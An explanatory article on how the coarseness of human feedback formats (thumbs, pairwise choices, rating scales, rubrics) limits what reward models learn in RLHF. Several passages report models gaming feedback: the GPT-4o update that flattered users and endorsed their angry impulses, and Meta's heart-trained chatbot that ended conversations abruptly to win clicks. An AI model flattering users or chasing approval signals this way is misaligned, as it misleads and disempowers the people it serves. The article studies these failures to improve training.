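# Resolution of feedback signals and the fidelity of learned human preferences

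## What is the resolution of a feedback signal?

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picks the better of two answers, gives a mark from one to five, or ticks items on a checklist. These responses usually record less detail than the person's opinion contains. Someone may find one answer slightly better than another and a third far better than both, yet press thumbs-up for all three. The resolution of a feedback signal is how fine a difference in judged quality its format can record. Fidelity is how closely the preferences a system learns from the signal match the ones people really have. Low resolution often reduces fidelity, though not always, and the loss depends on what the learned preferences are for.

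### From a judgment to a trained system

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training process. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a reward signal rates each answer, and they update the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

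People cannot rate every answer that this last stage produces, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments and fit a reward model to them, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number for each answer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, one of its early systems. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model, trained a reward model on human feedback, and then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. Developers can repeat the cycle, refining the reward model with new judgments of the improved language model's answers.

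The reward model learns only from the labels. If a label leaves out a distinction, the model can recover it only from other labels or from an assumption the developers built into the training.

### Four formats

The simplest format is a thumbs up or thumbs down, which marks one answer as good or bad. Lambert describes it as "a single bit" in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Many products collect this feedback from ordinary users.

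In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Anthropic used this format to train its early Claude models, ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers side by side, and the public comparison site Arena also lets people declare a tie. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-level scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers reduced those eight levels to a win or loss before training the reward model, discarding the strength of preference that raters had supplied.

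With a rating scale, a rater scores a single answer, typically from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The survey distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to combine the yes-or-no answers into one reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a desirable property and negative for a fault, and an AI judge, a language model that stands in for the rater, decides whether each criterion holds. Counting every weight as positive, the reward is the weight of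 the desirable properties present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With weights of 3, 2 and −1, an answer that has only the first desirable property and avoids the fault scores (3 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

### Thresholds and labels

Each of these formats maps something continuous onto a few labels, which engineers call quantizing. *Quantization* (Gray and Neuhoff, 1998) defines a quantizer by a set of cells, which are non-overlapping intervals that together cover the number line, and one output value for each cell. The borders between cells are called thresholds, so a quantizer with M labels has M − 1 of them. The oldest example is rounding to the nearest whole number. Both 2.6 and 3.4 become 3 because they fall between the thresholds 2.5 and 3.5.

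A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is a quantizer with one threshold, and a five-point scale is a quantizer with four. A pairwise choice has one threshold, set at zero, on the difference between two answers. An atomic rubric applies a one-threshold quantizer to each criterion.

Rounding never errs by more than half a unit because it has unlimited labels. A feedback scale has a top and a bottom label, so its outermost cells are unbounded, and every answer above the highest threshold gets the same mark, however good it is. More importantly, an engineer who designs a quantizer chooses its thresholds and knows them, but nobody can directly observe a rater's thresholds, and another rater's may be different.

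To illustrate these losses, suppose four answers to one prompt have latent qualities of 1, 2, 2.5 and 6. Latent quality is the unobserved number that a model assumes lies behind a person's judgment. The rater gives a thumbs-up to any answer with a quality above 1.5, and uses cut-offs of 0.75, 1.75, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. When comparing two answers, the rater always picks the better one.

| Answer | Latent quality | Thumb | Five-point rating | Place by comparisons |
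|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | down | 2 | fourth |
| B | 2 | up | 3 | third |
| C | 2.5 | up | 3 | second |
| D | 6 | up | 5 | first |

The thumb rating separates A from B, which differ in quality by 1, but not B from D, which differ by 4. The position of a threshold can therefore matter as much as the number of thresholds. The five-point scale separates D from the rest but gives B and C the same label, even though labels 1 and 4 go unused. Comparisons separate all four answers, but they would give the same order if D had a quality of 2.6 or of 600. The rating scale is therefore better than comparisons at showing that D is exceptional and worse at telling B from C, so "finer" has no single meaning across formats.

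### What the numbers on a scale mean

The type of scale determines whether it is valid to average labels such as 2, 3 and 5. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without defeating the scale's purpose.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and any one-to-one relabeling is allowed. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, puts things in order, and any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the only permissible change is to multiply by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so the only permissible change is to multiply by a positive constant. Stevens's rule, as *Statistics and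 Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, is to use only statistics that stay the same under every permissible change.

To apply the rule to the example, suppose one AI system gives answer A half the time and answer D half the time, while a rival always gives C. Their average ratings are 3.5 and 3, so the mixed system scores higher. If we replace the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5, the order stays the same, but the averages become 3.5 and 4, and the rival scores higher. If the ratings are only ordinal data, they give no reason to prefer either set of numbers. The latent averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the original labels happened to rank the systems correctly.

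Stevens granted the averaging of ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to useful results, even though the means are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. Machine learning researchers tend to be less careful. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, classes ratings as cardinal feedback on the grounds that they capture the magnitude of a preference. But cardinal data are numbers whose differences can be compared and added, so by Stevens's test a five-point rating qualifies only if its steps are equal. The steps in the example are unequal, since the cells for 2, 3 and 4 have widths of 1, 1.25 and 2.

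### From choices to scores

Comparisons carry only order, yet a reward model must output numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which drops the assumption that raters always pick the better answer. If answers i and j have latent qualities rᵢ and rⱼ, then

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

This is the logistic function of the difference. Raters choose each of two equal answers half the time. For the four answers above, the formula predicts that raters will prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 62%, and D to C 97%.

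Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Doubling every score does change the predictions, and B would then beat A 88% of the time. The rate at which raters disagree therefore sets the unit of quality, and if they never disagree, the unit is lost. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", so what it shows about the size of a difference in quality depends on how good the approximation is.

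### Two measures of information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is, on average, about a label before seeing it. If each label occurs with probability p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A book chapter from the publisher Manning gives the entropy of a fair coin as 1 bit, of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as about 0.47, and of a fair die as about 2.58. A thumb has two possible labels, so it can carry at most 1 bit, while a five-point rating can carry at most 2.32. If the four answers are equally likely, the thumb in the example carries 0.81 bits and the rating 1.5, against the 2 bits needed to identify the answer exactly. Entropy does not measure meaning, however, so a rater who decides every thumb by tossing a fair coin produces a full bit each time but conveys nothing about quality.

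Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown number can be estimated from an observation. For an observation x with probability p(x | θ), where θ is the unknown number, it is the average squared slope of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ. *Spatial Information in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* (2014) gives the intuition that an observation is more informative the more it changes for a given change in the unknown. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that the information from independent observations adds up, and that for yes-or-no data it equals one divided by the variance of the estimated share. For example, if 80% of people like an answer, 100 independent thumbs provide 100 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 625 units of information about that share, which gives a standard error of 1/√625, or 4 percentage points. The noiseless thumb in the example stays "up"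 when B's quality rises from 2 to 2.3, so it carries no Fisher information about B's quality, even if it is repeated a thousand times.

### Coarseness, noise and bias

That last result shows why it is important to distinguish noise from other causes of poor labels. A label can be poor because the format offers too few options (coarseness), because the label varies by chance (noise), or because it measures the wrong thing (bias), and each problem has a different remedy.

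B and C both get a 3 because the scale is coarse. If every rater applies the same thresholds consistently, more ratings will only produce more threes. Ratings can also be noisy. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered a choice between two answers that were very close in content, and a user may easily choose differently on another day. More labels do reduce this noise, because independent errors average out.

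OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of bias. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favors agreeable answers, had likely amplified the problem. More ratings or a finer scale would not have fixed this. Suppose answer A flatters the rater and the flattery adds 2 points to its judged quality. A then appears to have a quality of 3 and overtakes both B and C. A hundred-point scale would record that inflated quality more precisely but would not correct it.

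In practice the three faults occur together, and reducing one can increase another. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, numerical ratings capture more than a choice between two answers, but they are also noisier, because raters use the scale inconsistently and drift toward its middle. Noise can also be useful. Engineers sometimes add it before quantizing, a technique known as dither, so that averaging many labels recovers detail lost in any single one.

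### Order, size and decisions

Fidelity also needs a careful definition, because learned preferences can match real ones in order, in the size of differences, or in the decisions they lead to. For example, a reward model trained on noiseless comparisons might give A, B, C and D the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is correct, but the sizes of the differences are wrong, since D scores only one point above C when the true gap is 3.5.

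Whether errors in the size of the gaps between scores matter depends on the decision. The learned scores correctly rank D as the single best answer. But they average 2.5 for the system that mixes A and D equally and 3 for the rival that always gives C, so training on them would favor the rival, although the mixed system is better by a full point of latent quality. A cruder reward model that scores A, B, C and D as 0, 0, 0 and 1 gets both decisions right, even though it cannot order A, B and C.

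Developers commonly check a reward model by how often it predicts which answer a rater chose, which tests whether it orders answers correctly. Lambert warns that this accuracy is a different target from the quality of the final trained model. The same caution applies to claims that simple feedback is enough. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzed HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human judgments from the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that binary preferences already held most of the information needed to recover raters' aggregated preference, with scores and written comments adding only a modest amount. This is good evidence about the direction of a preference, but much weaker evidence about decisions that depend on how much better one answer is. The survey also says that how informative a format is depends on the objective.

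## What does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down record?

A thumbs-up records that an answer was better than the user's threshold, but not how much better or where the threshold was. In the four-answer example, B and D both got a thumbs-up, so a system that learns only from that rater's thumbs has no evidence that D is better. A user with a threshold of 4 would separate B from D, but would give A, B and C the same thumbs-down.

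### Good answers and lenient users

In a real product, different people usually rate different answers. Suppose a lenient user with a threshold of 0.5 sees A, and a strict user with a threshold of 3 sees C. A gets a thumbs-up and C gets a thumbs-down, although C is better by 1.5 points. The label depends only on the gap between the answer's quality and the user's threshold, so a thumbs-up can result from either a good answer or a lenient user. A pairwise choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both answers, so their leniency cancels out.

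Developers could estimate each user's leniency if many users rated the same answers, but most users rate only the replies to their own prompts. A user who approves of 95% of those replies may be easy to please, or may ask questions that the system answers well. When many users rate one answer, the share who approve is the share whose thresholds for approval lie below its quality, so random variation in thresholds can help developers estimate that quality.

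### Lopsided labels

If users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time, each label carries only about 0.47 bits on average, like the lopsided coin described earlier. Most of that comes from the rare thumbs-down, which carries 3.32 bits. A thumbs-up carries 0.15 because it is more predictable.

When nearly all thumbs point the same way, they are also poor at measuring further improvement. Suppose a user's judgment varies by chance, so that the probability of a thumbs-up, p, is a logistic function of quality minus threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, B gets a thumbs-up 62% of the time and D gets one 99% of the time. A thumbs-up share near 99% is easy to estimate precisely, but it barely moves when quality changes. The Fisher information that one thumb provides about quality is p(1 − p). This is 0.235 for B and 0.011 for D, so estimating D's quality as precisely as B's would take about 22 times as many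 thumbs.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also omits the reason for the judgment. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much that omission matters when a model revises a faulty answer. They had one model insert errors into good answers and write feedback at three levels of detail, then asked other models to fix the answers. Without feedback, the smaller of two models fixed 49% of the errors. Telling it only that the answer was wrong raised this to 60%, naming the problem raised it to 66%, and explaining the fix raised it to 81%. Saying only that the answer was wrong therefore gave about a third of the improvement that explaining the fix did. This estimate favors the thumbs-down, because every complaint in the experiment was justified.

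### Who clicks

Users rate very few messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of messages at Meta, where users can hold down on a chatbot's message to add one.

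People who click are not a random sample of users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of the user messages it examined, which it attributes to satisfied users often just leaving. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive remarks were rare, and that negative ones were frequent in later turns. Both studies concern what users write, but the same habits would distort clicks.

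A short calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Let q be the share of interactions that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. If everyone who clicks does so honestly, the share of thumbs that point up is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

If 80% of interactions satisfy users, and users click 1% of the time when satisfied and 4% of the time when dissatisfied, half the thumbs point up. A product that satisfies users in only 50% of interactions would produce the same number of thumbs and the same even split if users clicked 1.6% of the time whether or not they were satisfied. Collecting more thumbs would not distinguish the two products. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, attribute this problem to having only two counts (thumbs up and thumbs down) from which to estimate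 three unknowns (the satisfaction rate and the two click rates).

Morandi and Viswanathan, of the networking company Cisco, tested a remedy on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. They counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied. The raw share of thumbs-up was 26%, an error of 36 points. Their remedy, a statistical model that started from rough assumptions about click rates, estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

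The correction's accuracy depended mostly on its assumptions. It assumed a typical click rate of 7% for satisfied users, which is also the average rate in the simulation. When the simulated users clicked regardless of satisfaction, the correction was off by 12.5 points and the raw share by only 2.5. It is doubtful that operators can estimate the necessary rates from their own feedback data, as Morandi and Viswanathan suggest they can. In the example above, thumbs-up and thumbs-down arrive in equal numbers even though dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click. An operator would need outside evidence, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

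### Training on one label at a time

Thumbs also require a different training method from comparisons, because each label rates a single answer to its own prompt, with no rival answer. One option is to train the reward model as a classifier that gives each answer a score r and predicts a thumbs-up with probability 1 / (1 + e^−r). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rival's quality fixed at zero, so it assumes that every user has the same threshold for giving a thumbs-up. If some kinds of prompt attract lenient users, the answers to those prompts get higher scores.

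Developers can also skip the reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced the best-known way to do so, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They took the idea from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO first computes

r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is the average of r over answers that the model in training would itself produce. The value of an example is then

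- v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the user liked the answer
- v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the user disliked it

Here σ is the logistic function, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers. The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight that applies to each answer. With both weights at 1, β at 0.1, z₀ at 2 and r at 5, the loss is 0.43 for a liked answer and 0.57 for a disliked one. Training lowers the loss by pushing r above the reference point z₀ for liked answers and below it for disliked ones. If the model inflates r crudely, z₀ rises too and the loss does not fall.

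Sampling enough answers to calculate z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a biased estimate that takes little compute. They match each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, average the resulting values of r, and replace a negative average with zero.

KTO uses the same reference point for every example in a batch, whichever user gave the rating. The reference point depends on how far the model has moved from where it started, not on the user's threshold, so KTO cannot separate a user's leniency from the quality of an answer either. Its weights stop the more common label from dominating training, but they add no information about the answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight on liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total on disliked ones. If 90% of ratings are thumbs-up, that means weighting each thumbs-down 6 to 9 times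 as heavily as a thumbs-up.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairwise choices, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of math problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40% after DPO. When they discarded 90% of the liked answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. Other researchers have since adapted KTO, for example to models that generate text by diffusion in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) and to programming in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

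But these experiments provide little evidence about thumbs from real users. Ethayarajh and colleagues made their binary labels by splitting up comparisons, labeling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. A single judge had therefore weighed both answers to the same prompt, so differences in leniency had mostly canceled before training began. They also ran a test with only one answer per prompt, in which KTO beat the original answers 63% of the time and DPO 60%. The margin on each figure was nearly 4 points, so the two methods tied, and the labels still came from comparisons. The results show that a training method can work without pairs, but it may still need the control for leniency that pairs provide.

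### Training on real clicks

Han and colleagues used real clicks to train a classifier that predicts whether a response will receive a heart. They trained it on a million responses from Meta's chatbot and counted any response without a heart as a negative example. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the data. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users.

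They then used the classifier as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, and varied only its weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The larger gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score dropped by 16% at the higher weight and by 4% at the lower one.

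Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of responses with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended for no reason. Han and colleagues also found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. The classifier closely matched what users click on, but a heart often marks a warm tone or a farewell, so training rewarded those.

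### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, staff saw that the model's behavior was wrong, and they changed its system prompt that night to limit the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

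The update included the reward signal built from thumbs, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI suspects that together they weakened its main reward signal and caused the flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But no test specifically measured flattery, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. OpenAI trusted the trial and later called this the wrong decision. Its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts such ratings, so the trial was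 not an independent check.

The OpenAI case is weak evidence about thumbs in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can make flattery worse in some cases. Meta's experiment is better evidence that rewarding clicks changes a model's behavior, because only the weight on the clicks varied.

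The GPT-4o case does illustrate that users reward some things that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Who's in Charge?*, which examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up at above-average rates. These ratings come only from people who chose to click, and Sharma and colleagues note that the pattern could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI.

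A finer scale might reduce the reward for flattery in some cases. Suppose flattery raises the judged quality of answer A from 1 to 1.6, enough to turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up. A real improvement from B's quality to D's doesn't change the thumbs rating. On the five-point scale from the earlier example, the same flattery leaves A's rating unchanged, while the real improvement raises the rating from 3 to 5. But a larger boost from flattery, such as the 2 points in the earlier example, would raise the five-point rating too. The problem also isn't confined to thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

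## How many points does a rating scale need?

Five to seven points are enough for most ratings. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has one threshold, and each additional threshold separates answers more finely. But the gains shrink quickly, and chance variation in raters' judgments soon limits precision more than the number of points does.

### What each extra label adds

Suppose the latent quality of answers follows a normal distribution. We can measure how much of the variance in quality a scale keeps by replacing each label with the average quality of the answers that receive it. The scale keeps the variance between those averages and loses the variance among answers that share a label.

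With two labels, the best place for the threshold is the mean. Answers on each side are on average 0.80 standard deviations from the mean, so the labels keep 0.80², or 64%, of the variance. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) gives the best thresholds for up to 36 labels. Each threshold lies midway between the average qualities of the two labels it separates. For five labels, the thresholds are 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which puts about 30% of answers in the middle category, 24% in each category next to it, and 11% at each end.

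| Labels | Variance kept, no rater noise | Variance kept, half the impression is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 40% |
| 4 | 88% | 44% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% |
| 7 | 96% | 48% |
| 10 | 98% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

The last column adds noise, such as the effects of a rater's mood or a careless reading. If noise accounts for half the variance of a rater's impressions, even an infinitely fine scale captures only 50% of the variance in quality, and a coarser scale captures the same share of that 50% as it would of the whole without noise. Moving from two labels to five then adds 14 percentage points, and moving from five to seven adds 2. Halving the variance of the noise, for example with clearer instructions, would raise the five-label figure from 46% to 61%.

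Reducing a finer judgment to two labels, which statisticians call dichotomizing, therefore substantially weakens its correlation with anything else. Even with the threshold at the mean, the correlation is multiplied by 0.80, so 0.5 shrinks to 0.4. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) cites a simulation in which dichotomizing cut reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. The table implies almost the same loss, since 64% of 0.80 is 0.51.

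A badly placed threshold loses more information. If 90% of answers get a thumbs-up, the two labels keep only 34% of the variance in quality, even without noise. Longer scales have the same problem. Suppose a rater gives 2% of answers a 1, 3% a 2, 10% a 3, 35% a 4 and 50% a 5. Those marks keep about 75% of the variance, less than a three-point scale with well-placed thresholds.

### How finely people can judge

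The amount of noise is fixed in the table, but psychologists in the 1950s tried to measure how many levels people can tell apart. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed their experiments, which measured transmitted information, or how much a person's response narrows down what the experimenter presented.

The psychologist Garner played tones at between 4 and 20 levels of loudness and asked listeners to identify each level. However many levels he used, the listeners' responses transmitted at most about 2.3 bits, enough to distinguish five levels without error. The average across all the simple stimuli in Miller's review was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

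Hake and Garner tested whether the limit comes from people's judgment or from the number of labels available. They showed people a pointer at one of 5, 10, 20 or 50 positions between two marks. Some people could describe the position with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the numbers of the possible positions. Responses transmitted up to 3.25 bits in both versions, equivalent to nine or ten positions, and the extra numbers made no difference.

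Miller thought such results supported the seven-point scales already in common use. However, findings about loudness may not apply to the quality of an AI system's answer, which can vary in accuracy, tone, length and much else. When listeners judged sounds that varied in six ways, their responses transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 sounds. But they gave six separate ratings for each sound, so the result does not show that a single overall rating could convey as much information.

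Garner later tested actual rating scales with 4 to 20 options. According to Yang and colleagues, people's ratings distinguished better between items as the number of options grew, and Garner concluded that no single number was best.

### Experiments on scale length

Cox (1980) reviewed 80 years of research on the question in *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale*, and concluded that two or three options are generally too few, that more than nine add very little, and that no single number suits every purpose. Longer scales can capture more of what people think, but they also add noise if people cannot use the extra options consistently.

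*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) gives the most detailed direct comparison. It asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person answered the same five questions, about qualities such as cleanliness and promptness, on eleven different scales in random order. There was one scale for each length from 2 to 11 points, plus one with 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

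| Points | Agreement between first and second test | Correlation with overall rating | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

Reliability, measured by the agreement between the two tests, was significantly lower for the two-point scale than for scales of 6 to 10 points, and significantly lower for the 101-point scale than for those with 8 or 9. Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 points. Correlations with the overall rating, their measure of validity, also tended to be higher for longer scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

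That experiment probably understates how much information a short scale loses when a rater gives an AI answer a single mark. Preston and Colman calculated validity from the sum of five ratings per person, which partly makes up for the coarseness of each rating, since five two-point ratings can produce six different totals. The validity measure was also a 0-to-100 rating by the same person in the same questionnaire, so it tests whether people were consistent rather than whether they were right.

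Simulations also support a moderate number of points. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answering 30 questions, with two to nine options per question. Reliability and validity both improved with more options, but very little after seven, and the researchers put the best number between four and seven. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated agreement between raters and found no substantial gain as the scale went from 7 points to 100.

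Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) tested this with a personality questionnaire in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* They randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to answer using scales with 2 to 11 options or a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark a position. Scales with two to five options were less precise, but using more than six options or the line brought no further improvement.

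### Why the experiments disagree

Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion after giving 3,434 junior high school students a questionnaire on career interests in ten formats, from five points to a continuous line. The gains from adding options slowed at about seven or eight, but reliability was highest with 101 points and with the line. They argue that earlier researchers had underestimated continuous scales by cutting the responses into categories before analyzing them. Simms and colleagues, for example, divided their 1,000-point line into equal segments. Yang and colleagues instead analyzed the continuous responses directly, using a model from item response theory, which infers a person's latent trait from all their answers.

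Another reason for the disagreement is that nobody knows how quickly the noise in people's impressions grows as they get more options. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated constant and growing noise. When noise stayed constant, accuracy rose and then leveled off somewhere between 5 and 10 options. When noise grew with the number of options, accuracy peaked at 7, 5 or 4 options, depending on how large the noise was.

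Sun and colleagues consider growing noise more realistic, but they assumed it grows very fast. In all three cases, the noise was ten times as large with 20 options as with two. Preston and Colman's figures suggest much slower growth. Reliability fell from 0.94 with 9 points to 0.90 with 101, which means that noise grew by only about a third relative to the real differences between people. A fine scale is therefore unlikely to do much harm, although people found the 101-point scale the slowest and hardest to use.

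The choice of reliability measure also affects the result. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the personality comparison with samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Scales with fewer options had lower Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the answers to related questions agree. The difference disappeared with ordinal alpha, which estimates how well the continuous judgments behind the labels would agree. Ordinal alpha removes the effect of coarse labels by design, so this result shows that people's underlying judgments were equally consistent, but a reward model would still have to learn from the coarse labels.

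Most of these experiments compare people, whereas AI developers want to compare answers. Cox distinguished between scales that measure the person responding and scales that measure the thing being judged. *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992) notes that questionnaires of the first kind usually combine many questions. They can therefore tolerate coarser labels. An AI answer often gets only one mark from one rater. The evidence that two or three labels are too few should carry over to rating AI answers, but the best number may not.

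### When a more reliable scale is less valid

Reliability is how consistently a scale gives the same result, and validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. The best scale length for one is often not the best for the other. In the experiment by Simms and colleagues, scales with more than five options were more precise, but their scores did not predict outside criteria correspondingly better. Rakhshani and colleagues also found that the number of options had no systematic effect on validity.

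One cause is response style, a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people favor the ends of the scale, some avoid them, and some tend to agree with everything. These habits are stable, so they make ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, cite the psychologist Cronbach's old warning that extra options can increase reliability by letting such habits affect ratings more.

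For example, suppose that on a short scale, quality contributes 4 units of the variance in ratings, response style 1 and chance 5. Reliability is the share of variance that repeats, including style, so it is (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.50, while quality accounts for 40% of the variance. Suppose that on a longer scale, quality still contributes 4 units, but style contributes 3 and chance 3.5. Reliability rises to 7 / 10.5, or 0.67, but the share due to quality falls to 38%. The longer scale would give a reward model more consistent labels that track quality slightly less well.

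Viswanathan and Sudman suggest another cause. People may be able to make finer distinctions than they use when deciding. Shoppers who think of breakfast cereals only as high or low in calories can still rate them on a five-point scale when a survey asks, and may do so consistently. But the difference between a 4 and a 5 would not affect what they buy. Similarly, a rater may consistently give one answer a 6 and another a 7 without caring which one an AI system produces.

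Scales of different lengths may also measure different things. *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?* (Maitland, 2009) describes an analysis of more than 300 survey questions that researchers had asked the same people repeatedly. Two-point scales were the most reliable, ahead of scales with four, five and nine points, while six- and seven-point scales did worse. Two-point scales may have been more reliable because they record only whether someone is for or against something, which changes less than how strongly they feel.

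Finer scales are sometimes more valid. Sun and colleagues discuss an experiment by Haslbeck and others in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks, either on a seven-point scale or on a continuous line. The ratings on the line correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

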